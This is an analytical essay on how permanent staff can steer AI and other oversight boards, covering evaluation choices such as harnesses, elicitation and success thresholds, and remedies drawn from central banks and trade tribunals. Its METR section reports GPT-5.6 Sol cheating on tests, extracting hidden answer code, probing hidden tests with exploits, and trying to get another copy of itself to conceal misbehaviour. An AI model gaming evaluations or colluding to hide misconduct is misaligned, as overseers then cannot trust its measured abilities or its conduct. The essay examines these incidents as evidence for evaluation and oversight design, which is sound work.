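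The secretariat also identifies and manages the members' conflicts of interest. This work is necessary because 60 experts from a small field will have real conflicts. But staff could also use a strict reading of the rules to remove a difficult member from a case, for example because her university once took a grant from the company's rival. The strict reading is fair if staff also apply it to members who agree with them. Nobody can check whether they do without a list of the cases in which staff found a conflict and those in which they looked and found none.

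A group of 60 also has to divide up its work. According to a forum comment, *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, membership is not a full-time job, and members get occasional, specific tasks with deadlines. The source is weak, but the arrangement is natural for a panel of that size. Whoever picks the experts for a task can then influence the answer without writing any of it.

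If 20 of the 60 experts think a certain kind of risk is serious and 40 do not, a random draw of three to advise on a model will include at least two who take the risk seriously about one time in four. Someone who knows the experts' views can choose the three so that this happens every time or never, and can defend each choice by pointing to the person's expertise. Letting the elected chair and vice-chair choose would be safer than leaving it to the AI Office's staff, because the chair and vice-chair, though they have views of their own, answer to the other 58 experts.

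The power to send alerts is the members' best protection because they don't have to wait for a question, but they can use it only if they learn about the danger. An expert may notice a risk that all models share by reading research papers, but to find a fault in one company's model she will usually need test results or internal documents that the company and the AI Office hold. The panel can ask the AI Office for assistance, and how quickly and fully the Office's staff respond will affect which alerts the panel writes.

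So far, this describes only what the rules allow. By October 2026 the panel had existed for four months, too short a time to show a persistent pattern. The secretariat might turn out to be slow and helpful, or quick and domineering. The first useful sign would be an alert or opinion that embarrassed the AI Office. If one appeared within a year or two, it would show that members can get an unwelcome conclusion past the staff who prepare their work. If none did, the staff could have blocked it, or the AI Office could have been doing its job well.

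### Boards that companies create

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board to review decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Many of those decisions start with automated systems. The board's 2019 charter gives members three-year terms and lets them serve up to three. Members work part-time, with support from a full-time staff known as the administration. A trust funded by Meta pays for both.

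Users send in far more appeals than part-time members could read, so the staff sort them before a committee of members chooses the cases. The board is therefore most exposed to staff capture during this sorting. It publishes its reasons for the cases it decides, so outsiders can check those decisions against each other. But someone whose appeal wasn't chosen can't tell from the published reasons whether a member ever saw it. As on the device board, the members could check a sample of the appeals the staff set aside.

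Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their main power is to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority, so they don't normally judge individual models or read safety files. Trustees can re-elect each other, so they may stay much longer than a year and avoid the weakness of Weber's short-term university rector.

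This arrangement leaves little for a secretariat to capture. The trustees choose directors, which takes judgement more than technical files, and they can fill their own vacancies without anyone else's shortlist. But to decide whether a director is doing well, they have to know what is happening inside Anthropic, and the people who know are mostly its managers and employees. If those people hid a failed safety test from the trustees, they would influence the choice of directors on behalf of the company the trust is meant to hold to its mission. That would be closer to regulatory capture than to staff capture. A larger staff would help the trustees only if it worked for them and could see the test results itself.

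## Technical choices that can decide an AI evaluation before the board meets

Members of an AI board usually learn what a model can do from a test that somebody else ran. The testers must first make a dozen practical choices, many of which affect the figure the members see.

Suppose a government creates an AI board with seven part-time members and a permanent staff, much like the device board. The members decide to look closely at any model that can do a working week of software engineering on its own, because such a model might speed up the development of its successors. A company wants to release a new model, and the members ask the staff whether it can do a week's work. Six weeks later, the staff report in their briefing paper that the model can do 11 hours of work, well below the 40-hour threshold.

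### From the question to the figure

A common way to answer such a question is to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model would succeed half the time. The research organisation METR publishes these estimates and explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The staff first need tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Its estimate for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released months earlier, rose by 55 per cent. The subject of the tasks also matters. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models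 did better on software tests, and worse on mathematics, than their overall ratings suggested.

Somebody also has to decide how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. These people are new to the work, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in their own job. A task listed at 40 hours may therefore take an employee who knows the system less than a working week.

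The staff then choose which version of the model to test. A version that refuses dangerous requests may fail a task it could otherwise do. They also need a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test. METR tries a new model on a small practice set, picks a harness from several candidates and fixes failures that it considers spurious. This work is part of elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. Elicitation has no natural end, because staff might find a better prompt with another month of work.

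METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The time horizon it reports depends heavily on the success rate the staff choose. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a 50 per cent success rate, while a hospital would want one far above 80 per cent.

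Finally, the staff deal with runs in which something went wrong, and compare the result with the board's limit.

In this sequence, a choice is technical if people who agree on the question can settle it with evidence. It is a judgment about acceptable risk if they could agree on all the evidence and still choose differently, because one worries more about missing a danger and another about a false alarm. Most steps involve some of each:

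| Step | Technical part | Judgment about acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Does the task contain errors, and can a program score it reliably? | Which dangers should the tasks represent? |
| Model version | Is this the version the company will release? | Should the board assume that some users will get past the safeguards? |
| Harness | Does the software work as intended? | Should the test imitate an ordinary user or a determined attacker? |
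| Elicitation | Which settings improve the result? | How much effort is enough before concluding that the model can't do something? |
| Scoring | Does the curve fit, and how wide is the margin of error? | Which success rate is worrying? |
| Invalid runs | Did the run crash, or did the model cheat? | Should a doubtful run count for or against the model? |
| Threshold | Can the test measure anything at this level? | At what level should the board act? |

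Members will probably debate the threshold, because it is the only step that looks like policy. An engineer who thinks the 40-hour limit is too strict can make it easier to stay under by testing with a simpler harness or counting doubtful runs as failures. Unlike an agenda setter, she needs no votes to do either. She may also make the same choices without any view about the limit, because someone has to make them before the test can run.

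### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

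The time horizon depended on what METR did with these runs:

| Runs in which METR detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each method has an obvious flaw. Counting a run that used a shortcut as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Any cheating that METR missed also counts as a success in all three figures. METR thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect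 how often a model cheats, so rewriting one sentence might have changed the estimate.

METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

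Suppose the AI board's briefing paper had covered this model and given only the 11-hour figure. The figure would be honest and follow the tester's usual method, but a member would conclude that the model was at little more than a quarter of the limit. With all three figures, she would see that the limit falls between them, so the test hasn't answered her question. She could then ask for new runs with the shortcuts closed. She would also want to know that the remaining reassurance came partly from the company's own scores.

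A single number would also leave out the cheating, which may matter more to her than the time horizon. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents, because worse tendencies would then probably be discovered too. It added that a better-behaved successor might worry it more, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Another reader could accept the same facts and find the incidents alarming. If staff included only one of these readings in a briefing paper, they would be judging the risk on the members' behalf.

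METR published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them, so the case is no evidence of staff capture.

### ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness made a similar difference in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-3 is the foundation's collection of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

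The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about 19,000 dollars compared with 26,000.

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Across reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the other. Chance may explain some of the smaller differences, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Its testing policy also caps a run at 10,000 dollars, but every published cost for Astra exceeds that. Perhaps each cost covers several runs, or someone made an exception for an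 important model.

Neither score is the true one. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since all their models work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer would get. A board that worried about misuse would need the higher figure, because a capable attacker won't give up useful memory features to keep a comparison fair. (ARC-AGI-3 itself doesn't measure danger. ARC Prize stresses that its games have a narrow scope and fixed rules, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.)

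Before Astra appeared, OpenAI had argued for different settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). It complained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Turning on two features that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup for official scores to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing clearly labelled results from both kinds of harness.

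A company is often right about how to get the best from its model, and OpenAI made its case in public with figures that others could check. But OpenAI also wanted a high score. In a test for dangerous abilities, it might prefer a low score and would have less reason to mention a setting that tripled the result. Testers who rely on a developer's advice about the harness may therefore get worse help when the developer wants a low score.

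ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on another. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the outlet's own, compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra's score was still eight times Sol's. A board that saw only the mixed comparison would have credited the new model with the whole improvement, although part of it came from the change of harness.

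### What secrecy keeps from members

Members could catch some of these problems by looking at the tests themselves, but there is good reason to restrict access, because developers could train their models on any tasks that became public. ARC Prize keeps its main test games private, signs confidentiality agreements with companies and asks them not to retain the data. It publishes replays of test runs, but its staff can't see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra. Three outside academics review its testing policy but not each result, much like a board that approves the rules and leaves the cases to staff.

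Confidentiality agreements can also restrict what testers report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under one, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR evaluation of another OpenAI model carried the same notice. A board member who read only a summary would not know that the tested company had approved the full report.

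Security clearance delays affect members more than staff, because the process starts again with every appointment, while an engineer who stays for ten years waits only once. If the AI board's most sensitive tests were classified and a clearance took nine months, a member with a three-year term would spend a quarter of it waiting. With staggered terms, just under two of the seven members would be waiting at any time, on average, and they would have to vote based on what cleared colleagues and staff felt able to tell them.

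Board members also can't repeat a test when only the testers have access to the model. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. A member with an ordinary account could try the public version after release, but she couldn't tell whether a different result came from the safeguards, the harness or a mistake by the testers. METR would like more access itself. It thinks checking whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

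### Two meetings a year

AI capabilities may change a great deal between meetings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it doubles nine times during a three-year term, which makes it 512 times as long, and it grows about 2.8-fold between half-yearly meetings. The result is sensitive to the doubling time:

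| Doubling time | Growth in half a year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2.8-fold | 512-fold |
| 131 days | 2.6-fold | About 330-fold |
| 165 days | 2.2-fold | About 100-fold |

The two lower rows show METR's estimates of the trend since 2023, using its new and old task collections. Changing the tasks more than tripled the growth that a member would expect over her term.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours when the AI board meets in January, and the board's limit is still 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the members hear in July that it is 34 hours. It passes 40 about a month later and reaches 96 by the next meeting in January. In the five months before that meeting, the staff have to decide whether to call an extra meeting, tell the chair privately or wait. If the members haven't told them which to do, the staff are in effect deciding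 how long the limit can go unenforced.

The board would be unwise to rely on these projections. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Nine doublings from 12 hours would give 6,144 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work, and no test comes near that length. Understanding AI points out that people may disagree about whether someone did a long task well. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real jobs, and its researchers found that AI did worse on messier tasks. An AI that could do tasks 512 times as long would not necessarily be 512 times as dangerous. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are another reason for caution, since the highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap as large as the growth this trend projects over eighteen months.

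New measurements also don't arrive on schedule. METR tests some models late and skips others. When Metavert read METR's time-horizon page on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, it would have grown 2.4-fold between those dates.

Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, reports that models are mastering within months evaluations that were meant to stay hard for years. Whoever chooses the replacement evidence then has great influence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge how close its models were to automating AI research, but the models had already mastered most of its tests for this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's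 reviews found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. A board that met twice a year might have read about a passed threshold test at one meeting and an employee survey at the next, without voting on whether to replace the test with the survey.

### AI tools as board staff

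AI tools already do some of the work of evaluation staff. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating. People at METR flag others, and several reviewers check the flagged runs before deciding the scores. A board's staff could have a model summarise a company's file, grade answers or draft the briefing paper.

People sometimes accept a machine's suggestion too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Nobody appears to have measured whether members of an AI oversight board do this. The figures that Anthropic released in September 2026 cover how many cases reach a person in the first place. One of its systems reviews what AI agents inside the company have done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

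Suppose 200 of the flagged transcripts deserved a person's attention and the 50 that reviewers read were all among them. The reviewers would correctly agree with the tool every time and still miss the other 150. Reading all 100,000 by hand is hardly possible, so somebody or something has to choose which ones people read, and the important decision is how the tool ranks them.

Anthropic also used its own models to measure how much of its AI research those models do. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, and "collaborates" if it does large parts under close direction. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of the measured work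 fully autonomously.

The rating depends on the line between close direction and supervision, which reasonable people might draw in different places. If the raters moved one in ten of the "collaborates" cases across it, the share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" would rise from 26 per cent to about 32. If the model that rated the August records was newer than the one that rated the February records, the change of rater could explain part of the rise. It isn't obvious which way Anthropic's models would err, or that people reading the same internal messages would do better, and an outsider can't judge either question from the 26 per cent figure. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*,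 adds that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them check the ratings against the records.

Both the developer and the staff control a board's AI tool. The developer trains it and can replace it with a new version, while the staff write its instructions and decide which documents it gets. If the AI board used a model made by a company it oversees, and the model described that company's products too favorably, the result would be closer to regulatory capture than to staff capture, even if nobody intended it. If the slant came from the staff's instructions, it could become staff capture. Suppose an engineer tells the tool to leave out any fault that a later software update could fix. That instruction would affect every briefing paper until someone changed it, so it could produce the persistent slant of capture without further effort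 from her.

A written instruction is easier to examine than a habit, though. A board member can read the instruction in a minute, ask for a version of the summary produced without it and compare the two, which she can't do with an engineer's sense of which faults are minor.

AI tools might also make members less dependent on staff. The device board's file takes 100 hours to read, but a member with her own tool could ask it for every test in which the alarm failed and then read those pages herself. She would still need permission to put confidential documents into it, and she might not think to ask about low batteries. If all seven members used the same tool, the same mistakes could mislead them all, so using different tools would help more.

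## How a board can detect and limit staff control

A high rate of agreement between a board and its staff doesn't show whether the staff control the board, because the staff may have learned what the members want and stopped recommending anything else.

### Why agreement proves little

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) argues that the American Congress can control agencies it seldom appears to supervise. Congress can cut an agency's budget, influence who runs it and put its officials through a hostile public hearing. Officials who expect this will stay within the limits Congress sets, so Congress will rarely have to punish anyone. If agencies were obedient, Congress would therefore seldom hold hearings on them, give their budgets and appointments only a brief look, and know little about their work. Many observers had taken these same facts as evidence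 that the agencies had escaped control.

*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) examined whether an agency's work changed with the views of its overseers. The agency was the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, and the overseers were a Senate subcommittee. From 1964 to 1976, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer lending law when the subcommittee was more liberal, and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on labelling wool and fur.

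The subcommittee then shrank from fourteen members in 1976 to six in 1977, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating on a liberal campaign group's scale of 0 to 100 fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. In 1979 senators publicly attacked the commission as a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran point out that the subcommittee's earlier members had encouraged most of the work that the new ones objected to.

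Weingast and Moran's statistics end in 1976, so they don't measure how the commission's cases changed after the turnover. According to student notes headed *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objects more broadly that such theories show how Congress could control an agency, but not that it does. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee and had written much of the legislation that the commission enforced. As a Senate staff member, he may have exercised some of the control that Weingast and Moran credit to senators.

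The explanation that staff agree with a board because they anticipate its wishes also requires that staff have something to fear from it. If the device board's members cannot dismiss the engineer or affect her pay, and they leave after three years, she has little reason to guess what they want. Before a board takes a long run of agreement as a sign of obedience, it should check whether the last employee who displeased it faced any consequences.

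### Better tests

A board can learn more by watching what happens when members or staff leave. In an invented example, five of the device board's seven seats fall vacant together, and the minister fills them with people who have publicly called the old board too soft on alarms. Eighteen months later, the engineer who runs the alarm unit retires, and a stricter engineer replaces her.

| Eighteen-month period | Members | Head of alarm unit | Pumps approved with an alarm condition |
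|---|---|---|---|
| First | Old | Old | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Second | Five of seven new | Old | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Third | Same as in the second | New | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The board's decisions changed much more when the engineer changed than when the members did, which made little difference. Chance alone could explain the 3-point rise when the members changed (95 per cent interval about −13 to 20), but it is a less likely explanation for the 22-point rise when the engineer changed (about 4 to 39).

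Several other things could have produced the same table. The new members may have needed eighteen months to learn the work, so their strictness only showed in the third period. They may have chosen the new engineer because she was strict, in which case the members caused the change. Or companies may have started submitting more pumps for home use, where a silent alarm is more dangerous.

The board can partly check this last possibility against cases from a unit whose staff didn't change. Suppose the share of heart monitors approved with a condition rose from 12 of 40 to 15 of 40 between the second and third periods. Subtracting that rise leaves about 14 percentage points for the change of engineer, but the interval now runs from −13 to 41. A board with so few cases may never get a clear answer from this test.

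A board can look for staff influence by comparing the staff's drafts with the final texts. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because members can correct fifty commas and leave the one clause that will decide the next case. Someone should sort the changes into those that affect the result, those that affect later cases and those that affect only style. If the drafter had already heard what members thought, an unchanged draft may reflect their views rather than hers. She should therefore file her draft before the meeting, and each member should write down a provisional result and main reason before opening it. With these two records, a board could learn more about influence than outsiders can from text-authorship analysis, which at best identifies the writer.

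An independent second briefing comes closest to showing how members would vote without the staff's paper. Suppose that for each of 40 pumps, the device board draws two members by lot. Instead of the staff's paper, they get one by an outside engineer who has read the company's file but not the staff's recommendation. All seven members record a vote before they discuss the case. The two agree with the majority of their colleagues in 28 cases. In 11 of the other 12, they want a stricter result. If disagreements were equally likely to go in either direction, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance of at least 11 of the 12 being stricter.

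The outside engineer might be strict himself, so the board should use several. Members who know they are in a trial may also read more carefully than usual. At two days per member per pump, the trial takes 160 member days, nearly a third of the total time the seven members work in a three-year term.

### Analysts who answer to members

Board members with their own analysts can get answers without asking the people whose work they doubt. The Bank of England tried this after a public quarrel in 1999. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, had five members from inside the Bank and four from outside. The Bank's economic analysts reported to Mervyn King, a deputy governor who also sat on the committee.

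Lucas (1999), in *The bankers are fighting like cats*, reported that research requests from the external members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee passed through layers of management, and that the results often came too late for the decision. These members did their own research and even basic computer work. The insiders thought the external members were undermining the Bank's management of its career staff. According to The Independent's *MPC `outsiders' win research rights at the Bank of England*, the committee's demand for research had also outgrown the Bank's capacity, which may explain part of the delay.

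The Governor, Eddie George, announced a settlement that November. Each external member could have up to two economists, and the committee would meet six times a year to set research priorities, according to The Independent's *Bank of England strikes deal to end MPC resources row*. George called the quarrel a "storm in a teacup", but a parliamentary committee rejected that description and said the dispute had put the Monetary Policy Committee's reputation at risk, according to The Irish Times' *MPs upset at central bank row*.

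Donald Kohn, a senior staff director at the US Federal Reserve, spent several weeks at the Bank the following spring. In *Report to the Non-Executive Directors of the Court*, Kohn (2000) found that both staff and committee members thought the settlement had improved relations. But the external members were still hiring economists, and he thought authority over these economists was awkwardly split because the external members directed their work while a few internal members remained responsible for oversight and staff development. Lucas had reported a fear that ambitious employees would avoid working for the external members. Kohn urged the Bank to promote economists on the quality of their work, whoever it was for.

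The Bank of England (2000) agreed, replying that the arrangement was working well but that it would watch for a drop in contact between the committee and the main staff. This was the Bank's own assessment after only a year.

Nobody has shown that the extra economists changed a decision. *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* reports that insiders vote as a bloc more often than outsiders and are more often on the winning side, and its abstract concludes that the system favours the insiders' choices. But five insiders who vote together will outvote four outsiders, however good the outsiders' research is. *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making* tests how far the Bank's internal forecasts explain each member's votes. A board could use the same method to test how far staff recommendations explain its members' votes, though members and staff may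 also agree because they are looking at the same facts.

According to the New Statesman, Kristin Forbes, a former external member, found that votes against the majority fell from about 10 per cent in the committee's first sixteen years to 3 per cent from 2014. She did not think anything improper was happening. Her count, like any count of agreements, can't distinguish deference from a shared view of the economy.

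The cost was up to eight economists for four people. On the same terms, an AI board with nine members would need eighteen analysts.

### Options, chairs and terms

When a board receives worked-out options, its members don't have to invent an alternative at the meeting. The Reserve Bank of Australia moved in this direction in 2025. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended something similar in 2024 after reviewing how the Bank of England makes and uses forecasts. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios beside its main forecast, and he wanted members of its Monetary Policy Committee to choose the scenarios.

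Letting members choose the alternative scenarios is sensible, because staff can pick weak ones. Many of the scenarios vary the assumptions about the economy instead of the interest rate, so they are not quite policy options, but they let a member see which assumption her vote depends on. Bernanke warned that the Bank would first have to improve its forecasting systems, which would take extra resources at least for a while. Smaller boards face the same problem, because staff need time to work out an option properly and members need time to read it.

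A full-time chair can follow a case between meetings and answer staff when a decision won't wait. The World Bank's Inspection Panel has had a full-time chair for years. Under its 2022 protocols, the chair directed the investigators' work, which she could hardly have done in two days a month. It is unclear how much this affected the Panel's findings. A full-time chair may also come to see cases as the staff do, or decide what the other members hear. The Governor who chaired the Reserve Bank of Australia's old board worked full-time, and he did not tell the board about his staff's doubts about the yield target. Members therefore need to be able to question staff without going through the chair, and someone other than the chair should run the office.

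Longer, overlapping terms keep members who remember old cases on the board. On a board of nine with evenly staggered three-year terms, three members have served for at least two years. With six-year terms, six have, and one or two have served for at least five years. Most of the board can then check the staff's account of a decision from two years ago.

External members of the Bank of England's committee serve three years and can serve a second term, according to HM Treasury's *Candidate Brief* (2024). Reappointment depends on an assessment of their contribution. A single six-year term would allow the same maximum service without the midpoint assessment, which on some boards would rest on the head of staff's opinion. But a poor appointee would stay for six years, and some good candidates won't commit for that long.

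### Term limits for senior staff

Pauwelyn and Pelc list term limits for staff among possible reforms of the WTO. If the head of staff has to leave after a fixed term, as board members do, one person's preferences cannot keep influencing decisions for twenty years. The World Bank set such a limit for the Inspection Panel's secretary in 2014 but reorganised the whole office six years later, so nobody can separate the effects of the limit from those of the reorganisation.

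Kohn reported that the Bank of England's economists were talented but young, and he thought high turnover had slowed the growth of the judgement that comes with experience. One cause of the turnover was that financial firms in the City of London paid far more.

An AI board's evaluators would have a similar choice, except that the obvious employers would be the companies they test. If all evaluators had to leave after seven years, one in her sixth year would have good reason to stay friendly with those companies. The limit would reduce staff capture but make regulatory capture more likely. Limiting only the head's term avoids most of this problem. The board could also pay a departing head for two years while barring her from working for any company it oversees. Spread over a seven-year term, that costs about 0.3 of a post a year.

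### Named authors and published papers

If a board names the author of each briefing paper and later publishes the paper, outsiders can check what members knew. Researchers could test who wrote early WTO rulings only because the WTO was then still naming the staff who worked on each dispute.

The Bank of England waits eight years before publishing transcripts of its committee's policy discussions and votes, along with the related staff briefings. External members can serve for at most six years, so all those who took part in a decision have left by then. The papers may help historians and might make staff more careful, but they come too late for members to use them to challenge a misleading briefing. A delay of one or two years would be more useful to the board.

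Staff may react by writing less. An evaluator who expects journalists to read her doubts might phone the chair instead, and then the other eight members would never see them. A company might also put pressure on an evaluator whose name appears on an unfavourable report. Kathleen Claussen, a law professor, argues that international secretariats need a degree of authority, independence and anonymity to do what governments created them for, and adds in *Old & New Dispute Secretariats* (2022) that some governments value the system's discretion. Her argument suits a court, whose parties chose to go there, better than a board that protects the public from dangerous products.

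### Drafting and deliberation reserved to members

Some trade agreements forbid panelists from delegating the writing of their decisions. *Annex 31a*, a set of dispute rules published by the British government, makes drafting the "exclusive responsibility of the panel" and adds that it "must not be delegated". The EU's agreement with Ukraine contains a similar rule. Members who have to write the reasons themselves must at least work out what they think.

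The reach of a rule like this depends on what counts as drafting. *Restrictions applied by Ukraine on exports of certain wood products* (2020) is the December 2020 ruling of a three-member arbitration panel that had no secretariat. According to Claussen, the panel acknowledged that its assistants had provided "substantial inputs, research, translation, and logistics support". "Substantial inputs" could mean a memo on timber law or forty finished pages. Claussen looked at six panel reports issued under trade agreements over about ten years. Roughly half the panelists had used assistants, and only this report mentioned what the assistants did.

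Panels with little staff support also have practical problems. Two panelists in a dispute between the EU and South Korea complained that they had to build their support system "from scratch". In a case between the United States and Guatemala, an office in Guatemala's own economy ministry administered the dispute and contributed to delays. Administrative work also costs more when panelists do it, because their hourly rates are higher than those of clerks.

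The Bank of England's committee is a better-documented example of members doing the writing, although they wrote a forecast rather than a ruling. When Kohn visited, the nine members built the inflation forecast themselves. Staff supplied data, models and alternative outcomes but left even small judgements to the committee. Most members liked this because the forecast was clearly theirs. But it took a great many meetings, and Kohn suggested that the staff prepare a starting forecast and recommend answers to minor questions. By the end of 2000 the staff were updating the previous forecast and suggesting which issues the committee should discuss.

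The Bank's committee handed some of the work back to staff within four years of its creation. The WTO's Appellate Body did the same with its drafting, but the Bank's committee decided on the change openly and kept control of the main judgements, so its change looks like ordinary delegation. The committee's experience also suggests that a complete ban on staff drafting won't last on a busy board. Members could instead write the few paragraphs that state the result and the reasons for it, and leave the rest to staff.

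Other rules keep staff out of the discussion. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, only panelists may deliberate. Its *Rules of Procedure for Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement)* give the secretariat administrative duties, such as supplying documents and arranging payment for panelists and their assistants. *Annex 31a* also allows only arbitrators to deliberate, but they may let assistants and note-takers into the room.

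A board can have staff answer questions first, leave for an hour, and return before the vote to correct factual errors. Members may find it easier to call a briefing paper thin when its author isn't in the room, but with staff gone, nobody may notice if a member misremembers a test result. This arrangement takes almost no effort, though it doesn't help members who have read only the staff's paper.

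### A package for an AI evaluation board

Suppose a new AI board has nine part-time members and thirty staff, and judges twelve models a year. Members work 24 days a year each, or 216 days in total, while the staff work about 6,600. A possible package would add the following each year. The figures are rough estimates:

| Change | Extra member days | Extra posts | Which route to control it narrows | What it leaves open |
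|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time chair who does not run the staff | 196 | 0 | Staff acting alone between meetings | The chair may adopt the staff's view |
| One lead member per model, who joins before testing and writes the main reasons | 96 | 0 | Choice of tests and harness, and wording that affects later cases | She relies on staff to explain the choices |
| Three analysts who answer to the members | 0 | 3 | Selective briefing papers | Analysts see only the data that staff and companies hold |
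| Second briefing on four models, drawn by lot | 36 | 0, since the analysts write it | A slant that nobody has noticed | The other eight models |
| Worked-out alternatives, and papers published with authors' names | 0 | 1 | Missing options and untraceable advice | Advice by phone |
| Two members check the register of cases every quarter | 8 | 0 | Cases that staff clear or return alone | Cases outside the sample |
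| Single six-year terms, and a seven-year limit for the head of staff | 0 | 0.3 | Control of the board's memory | Long-serving staff below the head |

The members would work 336 extra days a year, for a total of 552. Apart from the chair, each member would work about 42 days a year instead of 24. The Bank of England pays its external members 163,700 pounds a year for an average of three days a week, or about 1,050 pounds a day. At that rate, the extra days would cost roughly 350,000 pounds a year, plus salaries for just over four posts.

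The lead members are probably the best use of the money. A member who first sees a test result in a briefing paper sees it too late to change the test harness. With eight days per model, a lead member can spend six following the tests and two writing. She can't check the code, but she can ask how much effort went into elicitation and whether doubtful runs were counted as failures.

The second briefings take little of members' time but produce evidence slowly. After three years the board would have twelve of them. If the readers disagreed with their colleagues in a third of these cases, all four disagreements would point in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The board could cover all twelve models in its first two years, at 108 member days a year, and reduce the number later if no pattern appeared.

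These measures don't stop the head of staff from recommending friendly candidates for the board, so the appointing authority should find its own candidates. They also don't help against a company that hides a failed test.

### Where the remedies conflict

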